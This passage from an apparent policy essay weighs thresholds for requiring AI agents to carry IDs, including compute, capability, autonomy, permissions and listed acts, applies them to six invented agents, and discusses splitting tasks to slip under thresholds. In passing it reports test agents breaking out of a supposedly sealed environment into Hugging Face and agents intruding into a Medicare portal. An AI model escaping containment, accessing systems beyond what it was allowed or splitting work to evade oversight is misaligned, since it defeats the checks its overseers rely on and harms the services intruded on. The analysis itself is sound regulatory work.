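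Only the operator might know all of an agent's permissions. The bank and GitHub each know only about the account they hold. A regulator could inspect a company's records of what its agents can use, but few people keep such records at home. When the baker lends her agent a password, even the service that the password is for doesn't know that the agent has access.

A permission threshold works for access that someone grants deliberately, but agents can also acquire permissions that nobody meant to give them. Going by the permissions they had been granted, OpenAI's supposedly isolated test agents would have been below the threshold on the day they broke into Hugging Face.

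### The act attempted

The last option is to require an ID only when an agent attempts an action on a list. In their August workshop paper, Hadfield and colleagues compare this to the rules for people, who need identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash.

The list could combine the workshop's high-risk acts, such as renting AI chips, with two that Chan and colleagues singled out, making large payments and contacting people. They include contact because an agent that can persuade people to do things for it can have a much larger effect than one acting alone. They have in mind contact through telephone companies, messaging services and crowdwork platforms, where an agent could hire strangers for small jobs.

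The counterparty judges whether the threshold is met when the agent attempts an action. A laboratory that makes DNA to order knows what the customer has requested and doesn't need to find out how much compute went into the customer's software. The student's agent could correct spelling mistakes in her own files all weekend without an ID. The rule also resembles the point-of-entry checks that would make sector-specific rules more workable.

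Such a rule depends on the counterparty recognising that it is dealing with an agent, or asking everyone for identification. Banks already ask everyone when they open accounts, but a messaging service that did so would end anonymous accounts for people too. An operator could also avoid the rule by renting chips from a company in a country without it, or by having a person open the account and then hand it to the agent. Like any check at entry, the rule would not have stopped the agents that broke into the Medicare portal and Hugging Face.

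### Six agents, six thresholds

The table applies every threshold to the same agents to show how differently the thresholds classify them. It uses the European and Californian compute thresholds, $500 million in revenue for the model's developer, a 50% horizon of eight hours, autonomy level 4, and the permission threshold described above. The listed acts are opening an account, renting AI chips, ordering biological material, paying more than €1,000 and contacting a stranger.

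The six agents are invented:

- The chatbot runs on a large company's frontier model and has no tools, so it is strictly speaking not an agent.
- The calendar assistant uses the same model. It moves appointments in its owner's own calendar and asks first.
- The bank agent runs on a small open-weight model that a university trained with 10²⁴ operations. Its horizon is one hour, and it pays a bakery's invoices of up to €5,000 without asking.
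- The hobbyist's coding agent uses a start-up's open-weight model, with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and a ten-hour horizon. It runs unattended all weekend and offers changes to strangers' projects.
- The thousand test agents are copies of a large laboratory's unreleased frontier model in an environment that the laboratory believes is sealed.
- The sub-agent exists for one second. The baker's agent creates it, using a large company's small model, to look up one price on a public web page.

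| Agent | Compute | Revenue | Capability | Autonomy | Permissions | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier chatbot without tools | Caught | Caught | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Calendar assistant | Caught | Caught | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Small open-weight agent with bank access | Missed | Missed | Missed | Unclear: a narrow task, but no approval | Caught | Caught above €1,000 |
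| Hobbyist's coding agent | Caught by the EU line, missed by California's | Missed | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught when it contacts a maintainer |
| Laboratory's thousand test agents | Caught, if the law covers internal use | Caught, on the same condition | Unknown until the tests are over | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| One-second sub-agent | Missed | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

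Thresholds based on compute, revenue or capability would all cover the chatbot and the calendar assistant, which can do the least to outsiders, and miss the agent that can spend €5,000 at a time. Thresholds based on permissions or acts would cover that agent and leave out the other two. The calendar assistant would cross the act threshold, though, if moving a meeting sent an automatic email to a guest and the law counted that as contacting a stranger. Drafters would have to settle many such details.

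A threshold based on permissions or acts would leave out the test agents, because on paper they can reach nothing. A capability threshold has a more basic problem, because the laboratory may be running the agents to find out what the model can do.

Missing the sub-agent is harmless as long as it only looks up a price. If its parent gave it the means to pay, it would cross the permission line for a second, which is too short for anyone to register it by hand. Hadfield and colleagues want ID systems to record which agent each one came from, and to work for agents that last 20 milliseconds as well as those that last 20 years. The sub-agent could then carry a link to its parent's ID, and the law could apply its threshold to the parent and all its sub-agents together.

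### Seeing agents or preventing damage

The choice of measure depends on what the threshold is for, and people disagree about that. In 2023, Hadfield and colleagues proposed setting the line for model registration slightly above GPT-4's capabilities. Hadfield explains in a later article that they chose this point because the government could not see what companies were building beyond it, not because they thought the risk began there.

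She takes the idea from the political scientist James Scott, who calls this kind of visibility "legibility". Early states mapped plots of land and imposed surnames so that tax collectors could tell who owed tax and find them, not because those people were dangerous. On this view, a government should register frontier models before it knows how risky they are, since registration is one way to find out.

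A government already knows who runs OpenAI's commercial agents and can write to the company, but it knows nothing about an agent on an anonymous person's laptop, however weak the model is. If the threshold depends on whether the government can already identify who runs an agent, the law should cover many small agents and could leave out some of the most capable ones, the reverse of what a compute threshold would do.

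For agents, Hadfield focuses on whether a court can find someone to hold responsible for a transaction, and she doesn't apply a compute threshold. She points out that the agents of mid-2025 needed constant attention and could not buy groceries or a flight until the user had typed in a name and card details. Once the user no longer takes part, a court may be unable to find a responsible person. Her argument therefore fits a threshold based on both autonomy and market activity, though she doesn't specify a level.

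The workshop would require checks where a mistake could do serious harm, because each check takes time and reduces privacy. This spares far more people, but the government learns about an agent only when it attempts something on the list. If a new kind of harm appeared, officials would have no register showing how many similar agents were running or who ran them. Hadfield would accept registering harmless models to avoid that ignorance. The case for doing so is good if perhaps a dozen companies have to file paperwork, but much weaker if the requirement extends to anyone running an agent on a laptop.

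### Combining thresholds

Legislators can combine measures. The 2023 registry proposal used both a model's size and its capabilities, and California applies its heavier duties only to developers above both its compute and revenue thresholds.

A law might cover only agents that have both a high-compute model and permissions over other people's systems or money. It would sensibly exempt the chatbot and the calendar assistant. But with the European compute figure it would cover only one of the six agents in the table, the hobbyist's coding agent, and with the Californian figure it would cover none. The bank agent's model falls below both compute figures, and the test agents formally have no outside permissions. A law covering agents that exceed either threshold would be too broad, since it would include every agent in the table except the sub-agent.

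It would work better to give each party a threshold it can measure. Developers know how much compute they use, so a compute threshold could determine which laboratories must keep track of the agents they are testing. Operators know what access they have granted, so permissions could determine which agents need an ID. Counterparties see what an agent does, so a list of actions could determine when they must ask for its ID. Of the six agents, this arrangement would cover the bank agent, the coding agent and the test agents. It would also cover the sub-agent through its parent if the parent needed an ID, but it would not cover the other two.

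The coding agent remains difficult to place. Many people would like to exempt a student whose agent fixes mistakes in open-source projects, but under most of these measures her agent would look nearly the same as MJ Rathbun until the day MJ Rathbun published its post. Both ran with little supervision, had a GitHub account and offered code to strangers. An exemption for small contributions to open-source software would have exempted MJ Rathbun too. A legislature could exempt both agents and rely on penalties after harm, or require ID for both and make it very easy to get.

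### Splitting a task among small agents

Any threshold gives operators a reason to divide work into pieces that stay below it. For example, if a bank asks for an ID for payments above €1,000, an operator can have ten agents pay €900 each. Cash reporting has the same problem. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and it is a crime to split a deposit to avoid the report.

To notice the split, the bank has to know that the small payments come from the same person and add them up. This is easy if all ten agents use one account. If they use ten accounts at ten banks, each bank sees a single payment of €900. Requiring an ID on small payments would connect them, but then small payments would no longer be exempt. A compromise would be to require an ID on every account that an agent can use, and an authority record only for larger sums.

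Operators can also get around a capability threshold on some tasks by splitting the work among small agents. Suppose an operator divides an eight-hour job into 16 half-hour steps and gives each to a small agent with an 80% chance of success. If one failure ruins the job and the steps are independent, the chance of finishing is 0.8 to the 16th power, or about 3%. Now suppose the operator can check each step automatically and allow up to three attempts. The chance of completing a step rises to 99.2%, and the chance of finishing the whole job rises to about 88%.

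Dividing a job among agents below a capability threshold is easiest when software can check the results, as it can in much of programming. It can also do so in some cyberattacks, for example by testing whether a stolen password works. Avoiding the threshold this way is harder when the steps need judgment or depend on one another. Someone also has to divide the job sensibly, and if a capable agent does this, it may itself be over the threshold.

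A principal can also divide autonomy and permissions among several agents. Each of 16 agents may do one narrow task at level 1 while the group runs a business without supervision. One agent may have permission to read invoices and another to pay them. Judging all of a principal's agents together would address this, but it again requires someone to know which agents belong to whom.

Companies that run agents can see part of this if each sub-agent's ID links back to its parent's. But Chan and colleagues describe how a user could combine the outputs of two agents from such companies in a third system on her own machine, which the companies could not detect. She could also break a link by copying the earlier conversation into a new session by hand. A company could look for similar inputs from the same user, but it would have to read more of what its customers write, and Chan and colleagues think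 such measures may be justified only where the stakes are high.

A legislature could instead forbid splitting a task to avoid the duty, as American law forbids splitting cash transactions to avoid reporting requirements. Prosecutors would then have to prove intent. Dividing work among small agents is also a normal way to save money, so most operators who did it would have an innocent explanation.

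### Moving the line

At the pace reported in November, a fixed capability threshold would go out of date within months. A doubling every 3.6 months is about a tenfold increase in a year. An eight-hour threshold would have to rise to about 80 hours within a year to stay equally far below the best models.

Whether the threshold should rise over time depends on its purpose. If the aim is to see what is new at the frontier, the threshold has to move with the frontier, as Hadfield expected hers to. If the aim is to prevent harm, there is less reason to raise it. An agent that can work alone for a day does not become less dangerous because another can work for a week, although people may get better at defending themselves against it. The threshold might even have to fall if small models become capable enough to need regulation, a possibility Hadfield allows for.

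The procedure for changing a threshold affects how quickly it can be adapted to new technology. The European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. In California, the Department of Technology is to recommend changes to the definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature would have to pass them. The Commission's route is faster, but California's has elected politicians decide whom the law covers, which matters more if the threshold also determines who is committing a crime.

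People would also need warning before a new threshold applied to them, but at the reported pace, horizons would triple during even a six-month notice period. A regulator could apply the new threshold only to models released after the change. This would protect a student who had built her agent on an older model, but it would also give her a reason not to switch to a newer one, even if it were safer.

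A list of acts needs less maintenance, since opening a bank account is the same act whichever model the agent uses. Inflation would slowly lower a payment limit in real terms, and legislators would want to add acts after new kinds of incident. But the two acts that Chan and colleagues singled out in 2024, large payments and contact with people, would still belong on the list in December 2026, when the best models of 2024 are out of date.
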